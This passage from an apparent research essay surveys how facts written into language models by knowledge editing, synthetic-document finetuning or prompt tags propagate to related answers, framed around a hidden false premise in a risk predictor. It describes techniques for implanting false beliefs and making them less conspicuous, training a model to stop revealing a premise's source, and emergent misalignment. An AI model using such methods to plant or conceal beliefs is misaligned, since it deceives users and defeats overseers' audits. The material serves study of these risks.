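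Familiarity seems to matter even among true facts. Opus 4 scored 52% on a subset of two-step number questions that used better-known facts, compared with 31% on the full set. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower on the subset, at 53% compared with 60%. Using the subset also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so both differences are hard to interpret. Stronger evidence still comes from Karmim and colleagues, whose small models could not combine even well-learned facts about people who never appeared in composed text.

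Whether the same would hold for Astra depends on why it improved. Better text prediction might help mainly because a larger model has learned to use more of its familiar facts at more points in a chain, which would help little with a newly stored fact. Looping would instead make every stored fact, including new ones, available at every step, as it did in the small networks. If Astra's ability comes from looping, an invented certificate could affect its answers almost as widely as a real one.

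Tests on true facts cannot distinguish these explanations, because they use only old facts. A more informative test would repeat the experiment on Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language with a model of Astra's ability. Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of such questions correctly in 2024. A score near Astra's results for true facts would mean that such a model can combine new facts almost as well as old ones, at least when the second step is familiar. Replacing a fact that the model has already learned is harder, because the old fact may still be stored wherever the model used it before.

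## What follows when one stored fact is changed

A knowledge edit is the closest experimental equivalent of an unstated premise. Researchers write one false fact into a model's weights, then test whether its other answers change to match. Unlike the dam premise, most edits replace a fact the model had already learned, and the answers are names and places instead of probabilities.

Researchers write an edit as (s, r, o → o*), meaning that the answer for the subject s and the relation r changes from o to o*. In an example from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), the author of *Paradiso* changes from Dante to Mark Twain. After this edit, a consistent model would also give the United States, not Italy, as the country of citizenship of the author of *Paradiso*.

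### Two benchmarks of consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark with six kinds of test. The table gives an example of each, for an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

| Test | Example question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Yes, to Prince |
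| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes, to include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | No, Tyka Nelson still is |
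| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The team counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. Even so, average accuracy across the six tests was between 38% and 66% for the three editing methods. The models nearly always handled aliases correctly. On composed questions, GPT-2 XL scored between 14% and 39%, depending on the method and the type of question.

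Models were worse at getting the logical consequences of an edit right when it concerned a well-known entity. With ROME, a method that changes one layer's weights, GPT-J got 53.8% of them right for randomly chosen entities and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular entities have more related facts to update. For LLaMA, putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" scored 29 points higher than ROME on average.

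The other main benchmark, *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), tests longer chains, with questions of two to four steps and edits to one or more of the facts along the way. In a simple case, the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, so the prime minister's spouse must change too. In a harder one, the creator of the film character WALL-E becomes James Watt, and the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, moves its headquarters to Beijing. Asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, a model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, where Pixar is.

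Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-step questions correctly. After editing with MEMIT, a method that extends ROME to several layers, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-step questions correctly. Written reasoning raised this to just 11.8%, although it had largely solved the problem for the invented couples in Balesni and colleagues' study. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such edits hard-code an answer instead of giving the model new knowledge. They then left GPT-J's weights unchanged and stored the edits as a list of sentences, where a premise would be easy to find. When the model checked each step of its written reasoning against this list, it answered 38.9% of the questions correctly.

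### A fact that the model can state but not use

A multi-step score can be misleading because the edited fact can be either the answer to a question or a step towards it. In the earlier example, finetuning taught the model that a woman is a citizen of Japan. If a question identifies her indirectly and asks for her country, the answer is "Japan", the word the model was trained to produce. If a question asks for the head of state of her country, "Japan" is the bridge entity, and the answer is a fact the model already knew about Japan. The second question is a better test of whether the model draws conclusions from the edited fact.

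Shi separated the two in MQuAKE. In 241 of 300 two-step test cases for Qwen2.5 7B, the final answer was the newly taught one. Plain finetuning got 81% to 89% of such cases right on the three models tested, so Shi focused on 213 questions in which the edited fact came first and an unedited fact second. Each edit used one sentence stating the new fact and six paraphrases.

After finetuning, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B recalled the new fact 97–100% of the time. They had known 86–91% of the second facts before the edit. Each model answered only 30% of the composed questions correctly, compared with 54%, 51% and 52% on the same chains with the original facts. Their accuracy after the edit was therefore a little under 60% of their accuracy with the original facts.

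That comparison includes some questions the models could not answer before the edit. Of the chains they had composed correctly before it, they still composed only 35–37% correctly afterward. Scale helped a little, with Qwen2.5 14B scoring 38% after finetuning, compared with 61% for its own facts.

These scores are also generous, because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in a short output. Stricter scoring, which rejected any output that also named the bridge entity or the old answer, lowered the results to 11–21% for finetuned facts and 30–37% for the models' own facts.

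### Answers that fit the old fact

Many of the wrong answers would have been right before the edit. After learning that gelato came from Portugal, Qwen2.5 7B still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. Other wrong answers named the bridge entity instead of the final answer. After learning that the band the Fireballs came from England, the same model gave "England" as the head of state of the band's country. Errors of this second kind made up between 25% and 56% of the total, depending on the model and on which of two finetuning methods Shi used.

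One reason for the old answers is that the edit leaves part of the old fact in place. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, measured this in GPT-J after editing it with ROME. They asked the direct question and calculated a retain score:

retain score = (D − μ) / σ

D is the raw score the model gives the old answer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores for all possible next tokens. When the retain score was higher, the model gave the old answer to multi-step questions more often and the new one less often. This is only a correlation, but an editing method that also made the old answer less likely improved multi-step accuracy.

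The model may also have memorised the answer to the multi-step question and so never have used the edited fact. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that links the next Olympic Games directly with Asia, and so still names Asia as the host continent after an edit changes the host country from Japan to France. They attribute about 20% of failed multi-step edits to such shortcuts. In more than two thirds of the 3,000 chains of facts they examined, the starting entity and the original answer appeared together somewhere in Wikipedia.

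In some settings, edited models make other errors more often than they repeat the old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the original answer in 20.5–27% of failures and declined to answer, with words such as "unknown", in 31–45%. In the rest, they gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text. A failed edit therefore often changes an answer without correcting it.

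If a network with a silent premise reverts to its old answer, that answer is the honest one. In the dam example, it would return 0.20 for the probability of failure, which is correct. This makes the lie inconsistent but also limits the harm. A network that stops at the bridge entity could expose the premise. Asked why the insurer lowered its price, for example, it might answer "certified". A predictor that returns only probabilities could not return the bridge entity, so its failures would look like honest answers or ordinary noise.

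### Where the second step picks up its input

Shi explains the failures in terms of the hidden state at the end of the phrase that stands for the bridge entity, such as "her country of citizenship". Later layers have to use this hidden state to look up the country's head of state. Shi calls the layers that do this the reading window, and located it with two experiments on unedited models.

To find where the window begins, Shi took the model's hidden state for "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". Shi then used it to replace, at a single layer, the state at the end of the indirect phrase in a two-step question. Accuracy should rise if enough layers remain to use the new state. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 6% to as much as 20% when the state was replaced between layers 2 and 10, and fell back towards 6% when it was replaced much later. Accuracy was 34% when "Japan" was written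 in the question. These scores are low partly because Shi did not filter out questions whose second fact the model had not learned.

To find where the window ends, Shi took chains that the model answered correctly and blocked attention to the phrase from a given layer onward. The answer should stay correct if earlier layers have already copied the necessary information from the phrase. Blocking from an early layer removed 40–48% of the correct answers across the three models. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, 86% of the answers stayed correct when the block began at layer 22 and 99% when it began at layer 24. The window therefore extends through most of the network, but a bridge entity that appears only near the output appears too late to be used.

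Shi then repeated the replacement in the edited models, with the 213 questions phrased as sentences to complete. The new state was taken from the original model as it processed the new entity, and everything else stayed the same. For finetuning and several variants of it, accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, slightly above the unedited model's 51% on its own facts. Accuracy rose to 35–45% on Llama 3 8B and 45–51% on Qwen3 8B, close to what the unedited models achieved on their own facts. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second fact and the layers that retrieve it were therefore intact, and the failure came from the input those layers received.

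To identify that input, Shi calculated the squared distance between the hidden state at the bridge phrase and the original model's state for the new entity, divided by the squared size of the latter. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B, the median rose from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after finetuning. Training the model to answer "Japan" had therefore moved the phrase's state slightly further from the state for "Japan" at the point where the next step needed it. After finetuning, the phrase's state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in fewer than 40% of the questions, so the later layers mostly still received the old entity.

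This is the same mismatch between outputs and inputs that researchers had found in small transformers, but in models with billions of parameters and for facts the models had already learned. Independent work on older models supports this. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared successful and failed edits and found that attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer. After editing with ROME, Llama 2 7B answered 99% of direct questions correctly, but only 20% and 4% of the two kinds of composed question in RippleEdits.

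### Writing the fact in the form the model uses

If the input is the problem, training could correct it directly. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_LM + w × (L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on the sentence that states the new fact and on paraphrases of that sentence. It trains the model to produce "Japan" when asked for the woman's country. The weight w sets how much the other two terms count, and Shi used w = 3.

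L_read brings the bridge phrase closer to the new entity:

L_read = ‖h(d) − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here d is a description such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the woman's name, and h(d) is the hidden state of the model being trained at the end of that description. The target, e, is the original model's hidden state for "Japan" in "This is about Japan", at the same layer. L_read is zero when the description produces the same hidden state as "Japan" does in that sentence. Shi averaged L_read over four descriptions that the model had generated.

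L_keep stops the edit from changing the countries of other people:

L_keep = average over s′ of ‖h(d′) − h₀(d′)‖² / ‖h₀(d′)‖²

For each of three other people, s′, it compares the hidden state h(d′) for a description of that person's country with the state h₀(d′) in the original model. The training contains no multi-step questions.

Shi applied the two terms at the layer where the reading window ends. Applying them at layer 10 of Qwen2.5 7B, near where the window begins, was less effective because the state drifted away from the target again in later layers. At layer 24, the distance to the new entity fell to 0.16. This drop is expected because the method trains for it on similar phrases, so the real test is whether the model can use the fact in questions that training did not include.

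With LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5 7B answered 71% of the 213 composed questions correctly, Llama 3 8B 62%, Qwen3 8B 63% and Qwen2.5 14B 78%. Each model scored higher than it had with its own original facts. The method worked about as well on the three quarters of questions that contained none of the trained descriptions. It also roughly doubled accuracy on the first kind of composed question in RippleEdits.

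Shi checked that the target mattered by changing only e. When e was the vector that makes the model output the new entity's name, accuracy was 22–23%, below plain finetuning. When e was the name's embedding, accuracy was 25–27%. Even using the model's own state when the new fact was in its prompt gave only 25–32%. Across 18 methods and settings on Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of the reading window in which the phrase was closer to the new entity than to the old one.

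A fact learned in seconds combines more readily with other facts than one the model has known since pretraining. Shi's explanation is that pretraining does not store facts in the best form for combining them either. When Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5 7B already knew, without adding any information, accuracy on new two-step questions rose from 75% to 89%. Plain finetuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%.

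The method has been less successful when an invented person has several such facts at once. In a test that linked each person to three real entities, LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 8% to 34% on one set of questions and from 4% to 21% on another. Nearly all the evidence comes from two-step questions, so it doesn't show how well a model would use a premise written this way in longer chains of reasoning.

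### An edit that depends on the subject's name

AlphaEdit gets a new fact to combine with others without any target at the bridge phrase. *AlphaEdit* (2024) belongs to a family of methods, including ROME and MEMIT, that treat part of a layer as a memory. When the network reads a subject's name, it produces a pattern of activity, k, called a key. The layer's weights, W, turn this key into a value that helps determine the answer. An edit adds a change Δ to the weights, and in AlphaEdit's case the change should satisfy two conditions:

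(W + Δ)k = v* and ΔK₀ = 0

The first makes the subject's key retrieve the value v*, which leads to the new answer. The second leaves the layer's output unchanged for K₀, a large collection of keys from other text.

In Shi's tests, the three models edited with AlphaEdit answered 53%, 46% and 48% of the composed questions correctly, almost as many as they answered with their original facts. AlphaEdit writes the new fact into early layers, where Shi believes the model stores its original facts, so the new entity appears early enough for later layers to use.

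However, this works only if the question names the subject of the edited fact. In the second step, the subject is a bridge entity that the question does not name. When the edit applied to that step, or to both steps, models edited with AlphaEdit answered only 2–12% of questions correctly. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that an edit takes effect only when the subject's key reaches the edited layer. A subject that the network has to work out appears too late for that, so the network uses the old fact, which is still stored in higher layers.

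Experiments with small transformers had suggested that there would be this gap between questions that name the dam and questions about "the largest dam in the district". Here it appears in models with seven and eight billion parameters. One remedy is to edit the fact in both early and late layers. The method in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* does this. Yao and colleagues found that it scored 23% on one MQuAKE set with Llama 3 8B, compared with 10% for AlphaEdit.

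Plain finetuning seems to do much better when the edited fact comes last, scoring 81–89%. Some of this may be due to the edit leaking into answers about other subjects. After an edit, plain finetuning preserved only 26–42% of the facts the models had known about other subjects of the same relation. A model that now answers "Japan" when asked about many people's countries will also answer "Japan" for an unnamed woman, without working out who she is. Leakage is unlikely to explain all of the high score, because LEGIBLE did about as well on these questions while preserving more of the other facts.

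### Damage to other facts

An ideal silent premise would change everything it implies and nothing else, but edits often fail to do either. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods with RippleEdits on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, while 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. The 62.5% is well above the 30% in Shi's tests, but unlike Shi's figure, it also covers questions that don't combine the edit with a second fact.

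AlphaEdit had the highest rate of damage in that study, at 71%, yet Shi found that it preserved 93–99% of the facts about other subjects. Both results can hold if the damage is concentrated in facts about the edited subject. The facts that should stay the same in RippleEdits are about that subject, such as Prince's mother, whereas Shi's nearby facts were about different subjects with the same relation. An edit triggered by a subject's name would probably disturb other answers about that subject without changing answers about others. An invented certificate for the dam might therefore alter the network's answers about the dam's height or owner.

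*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating one fact can make a model wrong about facts up to five steps away that it previously got right. Larger models made more of these distant errors. The errors differ from logical consequences of the new fact because they do not agree with one another.

### Whether ordinary training could supply the pressure

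LEGIBLE and AlphaEdit show that standard transformers can combine a newly written fact with an old one in a single forward pass. The failure after plain finetuning therefore results by default from that kind of training, not from a limit of the architecture. But LEGIBLE needed an explicit target at the bridge phrase, and someone had to choose the fact, the descriptions and the layer. Someone who wanted to install a premise could do so quickly, since one edit takes about 11 seconds on a single graphics processor. For an accidental premise, ordinary training would have to supply the equivalent of that target and those choices, even though it optimizes only the model's output.

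Ordinary training evidently helps somewhat, since the models could combine about half of the facts they had learned in pretraining. Even a small weight w can also raise accuracy considerably. When Shi reduced w from 3 to 0.1, accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B was still 51%, compared with 30% when w was zero. Text in which the new fact has consequences might have a similar effect, because predicting the consequences would be easier if the bridge phrase were in the right state.

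For each edited fact, Yao and colleagues trained the model on practice questions that require the new fact. In one, the model is told that Japan is on page 6 of a book and China is on page 72, and it must give the page for a certain person's country of citizenship. With Llama 3 8B, their method, CaKE, reached 57% accuracy on one MQuAKE set, compared with 28% for finetuning on the facts alone.

Shi's breakdown suggests that most of this gain was on questions whose final answer was the newly taught one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 213 questions that required the new fact as a bridge. Self-distillation here means training a model on multi-step questions that it wrote and then answered with the new fact in its prompt.

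| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Plain finetuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| Self-distillation | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

CaKE's practice questions made almost no difference to this kind of question, and self-distillation helped only slightly. But both methods used a handful of training examples for each edit, so far more varied practice might still work.

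Another approach is to train for propagation directly. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) used a second network, a hypernetwork, to adjust how a model's weights change when it learns a new sentence. They trained the hypernetwork on thousands of invented facts so that the updated model would correctly answer questions about the facts' consequences. If this training generalized, teaching the model any new fact, even a false one, would also change its answers about that fact's consequences.

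On facts about familiar entities and relations, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters then answered 64.0% of composed questions correctly, up from 8.0% before learning the facts. The score was 34.7% when the real entities had not appeared in the hypernetwork's training, 33.3% when the relations had not, and 17.7% when neither had. A much larger hypernetwork trained on more than seven times as much data raised the score on familiar material to 98.5%. The score for new entities with new relations was almost unchanged at 17.8%, so the hypernetwork had mostly learned how to propagate particular kinds of fact.

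Even this limited success depended on training the hypernetwork on the consequences of each fact. When the team trained a smaller version on paraphrases instead, accuracy on familiar material fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. The paraphrases taught the model to restate a fact but little else, as also happened with Shi's finetuned facts.

Shi found a similar lack of transfer when rewriting facts that a model already knew. Using LEGIBLE on 120 facts of one relation raised accuracy on other facts of that relation only from 54% to 56%. Each fact had to be put into the right form separately. This makes it less likely that a network that has become good at using its true knowledge would automatically do the same with an invented premise.

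Training a network on seven sentences that state a premise puts little pressure on it to use that premise. The pressure might be much greater if the network were trained on thousands of varied documents written as if the premise were true.

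## When an unstated premise does spread

A model generalizes much more widely from a false claim when it learns the claim from thousands of varied documents than when it learns it from a few sentences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document finetuning to implant 24 falsehoods through generated news stories, textbook passages and academic papers, then measured how widely each one generalized.

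### Forty thousand documents about one falsehood

For each claim, the team started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. From this, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80. The team mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result, one claim at a time. For comparison, they put the claim in the model's prompt, using the best of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible. They also broke the description into single-sentence facts and used AlphaEdit to write these into the weights.

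They define the depth of a model's belief in a claim by how far the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it, maintains it under scrutiny and argument, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

One of the false claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used this claim, the team asked it for code to run a smart oven, advice on temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The last question is several steps from the claim, because maintenance spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth.

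Prompting and training on documents both made the model apply the claims in all three kinds of test, though less reliably when a claim was absurd. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It had done well in Shi's tests, where a fact linked one name to another, but these claims were whole narratives, and the edits often implanted one detail without connecting it to the rest.

The claims fell into four groups. The last column of the table gives the result of a strict test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The team implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in this model, then looked for a single direction in its hidden states that separated true from false statements on every subject.

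| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict with what the model knows | Separable from true statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports | 2 of 5 claims |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge | Yes |
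| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history | Yes |

Arguing against the more plausible claims rarely changed the models' answers. One model was trained on the false claim that Kansas voters passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. Voters had rejected it. When the model was told that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, it still answered that the amendment had passed. A model given the same claim only in its prompt gave the true result.

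The best predictor of success in implanting a false claim was the probability the original model already assigned to the false answer, which explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. A claim that a dam has been certified would be easy to implant, since inspectors often certify dams and little in the training data would contradict it.

### Stated consequences or inferred ones

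The model could write any amount of text before reaching a conclusion, and in the published examples it wrote the false claim down. So these results may not show that a premise can spread consistently while hidden, even though the spread looks consistent.

In one example, the model had learned that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios, a supposed discovery of 2018. It was asked to estimate the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. It cited the invented research as a reason for the programmes' growth and estimated $66 million, including research partnerships. A model with the claim in its prompt also cited it, but estimated $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit never mentioned the claim and estimated $23.4 million. Single answers cannot establish an effect,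 but these show that a model can mention a premise without the premise much affecting its estimate.

The tests measure stated use of a premise and could miss unstated use entirely because of how answers were scored. For estimates, the judge's instructions were not to count an answer as reflecting the false claim if it leaned in that direction but contained none of the claim's specific details. For questions about consequences, an answer that left out the false details normally counted as fitting the truth. A model that raised the maintenance budget because of hotter ovens, without mentioning them, would probably have scored as unaffected.

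Some of the other tests limited or removed written reasoning, but their questions were about the claim itself. When Slocum and colleagues varied how long Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, from nothing to about 1,200 tokens, its agreement with the claims barely changed. A model evidently needs no written reasoning to repeat claims from the documents. These experiments don't show whether it can work out a bakery's maintenance budget in a single forward pass.

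The documents may also have stated the claim's consequences. The model that wrote them worked from descriptions that included supporting background and possible implications, and it applied the claim in many settings. If one document discussed safety in bakeries that bake at 450°F, a later answer about bakery safety could come from memory rather than inference.

An experiment that changed how varied the documents were can support either reading. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions they used to produce them, with plain paraphrases of the description at one extreme. Variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but a large difference to its answers about consequences. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with the rest of its knowledge. But varied documents also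 state more consequences. A cleaner test would be to remove every document that touches on one consequence, such as the lifetime of ovens, and then ask the model about it.

Storing what the training documents said is unlikely to explain everything. The model trained on inverse cube gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, a topic the documents seem unlikely to have covered. Training on English text affected answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as much as answers in English, so the models had learned more than particular wordings. When an opponent pointed out contradictions, the models often gave reasons why both things could be true.

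Even so, models did not always answer in line with a claim they had absorbed. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that implanted beliefs may depend on context in this way, or may be a kind of role-play. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence against role-play. A model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but abandoned the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the trained models mostly kept to it.

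Implanting a claim took a great deal of practice. Answers began to fit the false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, compared with seven sentences for each of Shi's edits. The change to the weights, however, can be very small. In one variant, the team restricted the change to each weight matrix W to the simplest possible form:

W′ = W + b aᵀ, so that W′x = Wx + b (a · x)

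Here a and b are lists of numbers, and x is the input to that part of the layer. The update always adds the same vector, b, scaled by how well the input matches a. With this update, one pass through the documents worked much less well than usual, but ten passes implanted the claims firmly. A premise with many consequences may therefore take up little room in a network and still be hard to learn from a few mentions.

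The documents didn't have to look trustworthy. Replacing real institutions with invented ones made no clear difference. Models could still learn plausible falsehoods when every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make them believe something false. The notice weakened the effect only for egregious claims.

A premise learned this way tends to be conspicuous. Without countermeasures, the models brought up their implanted claims in answers to distantly related questions, and often named them when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. This is to be expected, because the training text is about the claim. Starting each document with a fixed marker and mixing in web pages made the models do this much less, because they learned to raise the subject mainly after the marker. These changes had little effect on how firmly the models held the claims, so someone could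 make a premise less obvious without weakening it much.

### The same kind of premise in the prompt

Testing a model on claims that its training never mentioned would rule out the possibility that it had stored their consequences during training. Sutradhar and Roger come close to this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026). They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many different falsehoods, each document preceded by a tag that stated its falsehood. They then put a new falsehood in the tag and asked ordinary questions. They wanted the model to treat whatever the tag contained as something it had always known.

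In one test, the tag contained the false claims that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model then had to estimate the elevation of Canada's capital or plan a visit suited to its climate and altitude. An answer counted only if it was consistent with these claims and never cited the tag or the prompt as its source.

The share of such answers to simple questions about new falsehoods rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 falsehoods and 86% after 10,000. Adding falsehoods seemed to help more than adding documents about each one. With 40 training falsehoods, going from 100 to 500 documents apiece raised the rate only from 28% to 32%. This suggests the model learned a general habit of accepting the tag's contents. On estimates and questions about consequences, the model did nearly as well as models trained on 10,000 documents about the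 falsehood in question, except when the falsehood concerned an event after its training data ended.

No training document could have stated the consequences of a new falsehood, so the model must have worked them out. But the conditions were easy, because the premise was in the model's input, accessible to attention, and the model could reason in writing before it answered. It also backed down more often when a user challenged it than models trained on a single falsehood did.

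The hidden states suggest that the model did more than pretend to accept the false statement. Sutradhar and Roger translated the states in the middle layers into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were common when the original model processed a false statement in the tag, and about as rare in the trained model as they were for true statements.

The researchers then rewarded the model for using the falsehood without naming the tag, even in its written reasoning. After this, the model cited the tag less often, including in new kinds of question. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training may have taught the model to stop mentioning its source without changing what it accepts as true. The premise is still visible in the prompt, but the answers and reasoning no longer show where it came from.

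### Facts that no document states

A model can also infer a premise that nobody wrote down. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, finetuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five unknown places with names such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained random errors of up to 200 kilometres. No single example was enough to identify a place as, say, Paris, but each place had about 5,000 examples, which together were enough.

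The finetuned models named the unknown city correctly 56% of the time when asked. They were also asked to choose a common food of that city from five options, four of them from nearby countries, and gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. Their training included no questions about food, and they had to reply with a single letter.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an unstated premise can affect other answers within a single forward pass. The premise appeared in neither the question nor the training data, and the model could not write it down. By contrast, Llama 3 8B used the stated facts about people like Nadia Hassan-Virtanen in only about 20% of two-step questions. The formats differ too much to compare the results directly, but the success with food needs an explanation.

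The premise may spread partly because it is an identity. If the network processes "City 50337" as it processes "Paris", a question about the city's food needs no more lookups than the same question about Paris. Wang and colleagues, whose work on risky choices showed that finetuning can amount to adding one vector, found something similar for places. They trained a vector, added only at the codename's tokens, that let Gemma 3 12B identify the city and answer other questions about it.

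The form of the training probably matters as well. Shi's edits trained a model to output "Japan" but left "Japan" in a form that later layers could not use. To predict distances, later layers must use the city's location, even though the model never has to output "Paris". Training on distances therefore makes the hidden fact more usable as an intermediate step in further inference. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

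An earlier argument about the dam was that a hidden premise saves no effort if training has to reward each false answer separately. That argument would be weaker if a premise learned from some answers spread to others, and training on the five thousand distances did also teach the models about food. Suppose training rewarded a predictor for many answers about the dam's insurance, its risk of failure and its place on a repair schedule, all of which made sense only if an inspector had just certified it. The easiest way to fit them might be to process the dam's name as the name of a certified dam. The predictor could then give answers consistent with the certification to questions that training never covered.

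Such inference was unreliable in the other tasks. After training on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions such as x + 14, the models could often write out the function and compute its inverse. The reversal curse did not appear, perhaps because the models had already learned how to invert simple functions. But when they had to apply one inferred function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only six points, even after practice with other functions. They had similar trouble combining newly learned facts about the invented couples. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, the models did better than the baseline but still poorly.

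The task closest to the dam involved coins, because the hidden fact was a probability. Some models trained on flips of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, others on flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. When asked which probability was correct, all the models preferred 80%, even those trained on the 70% coin. But the models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and from this difference the researchers could tell which coin 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had seen.

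Finetuning worked better here than putting examples in the prompt, although the reverse is more usual. With up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline on the places, the coins and a third task about hidden binary values. The finetuned models therefore probably formed the premise during training, since they would have struggled to work it out from remembered examples when asked the question. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because finetuning used many more examples and the models could not reason in writing about those in the prompt.

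One of the failures produced a false premise by accident. When the unknown place was Ankara, the models took it to be Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to a strong preference for famous cities from pretraining. Istanbul is roughly 350 kilometres from Ankara, and the models' predictions for distant cities were already off by 283 kilometres on average, so the mistake may have raised their training loss only slightly. It would also be hard to notice in the models' answers, because both cities are in Turkey and have similar food.

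Bengio and colleagues worry about this kind of error, though nothing here suggests a motive. The premise was close to the truth and more familiar than the truth, which was enough for it to spread.

Later work has extended these findings but has not made them look dependable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the reverse, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples. Wang and colleagues reproduced the results on places and functions by changing a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. When they finetuned all the layers, the model learned its training task but almost never identified the hidden fact, and they suspect that it overfitted. The original results improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so current models may do considerably better.

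### One state behind every answer

The widest spread comes from training that changes a model's general character. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models finetuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The finetuning changed hidden states in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. A model's hidden states before finetuning partly predicted how badly it would answer a particular question. Finetuning seems to make a shared change across questions, while the original network determines how much each answer changes.

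A state that is present at every question avoids the two-step lookup, because the network does not have to retrieve it. If training adds a vector v to the hidden state in some middle layer, every later layer receives it, whatever the question. For a small v, the effect on the score of an answer y to a question x is approximately

change in score(y) ≈ v · g(x, y)

where g(x, y) measures how strongly each part of the hidden state affects that score. One vector can therefore shift thousands of answers at once, each by an amount that depends on how the network already processes the question.

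The same approximation indicates which untrained answers will move. If training on n answers builds up v as a weighted sum of their vectors g₁ to gₙ, with weights c₁ to cₙ, then the score of a new answer changes by about

c₁(g₁ · g_new) + … + cₙ(gₙ · g_new)

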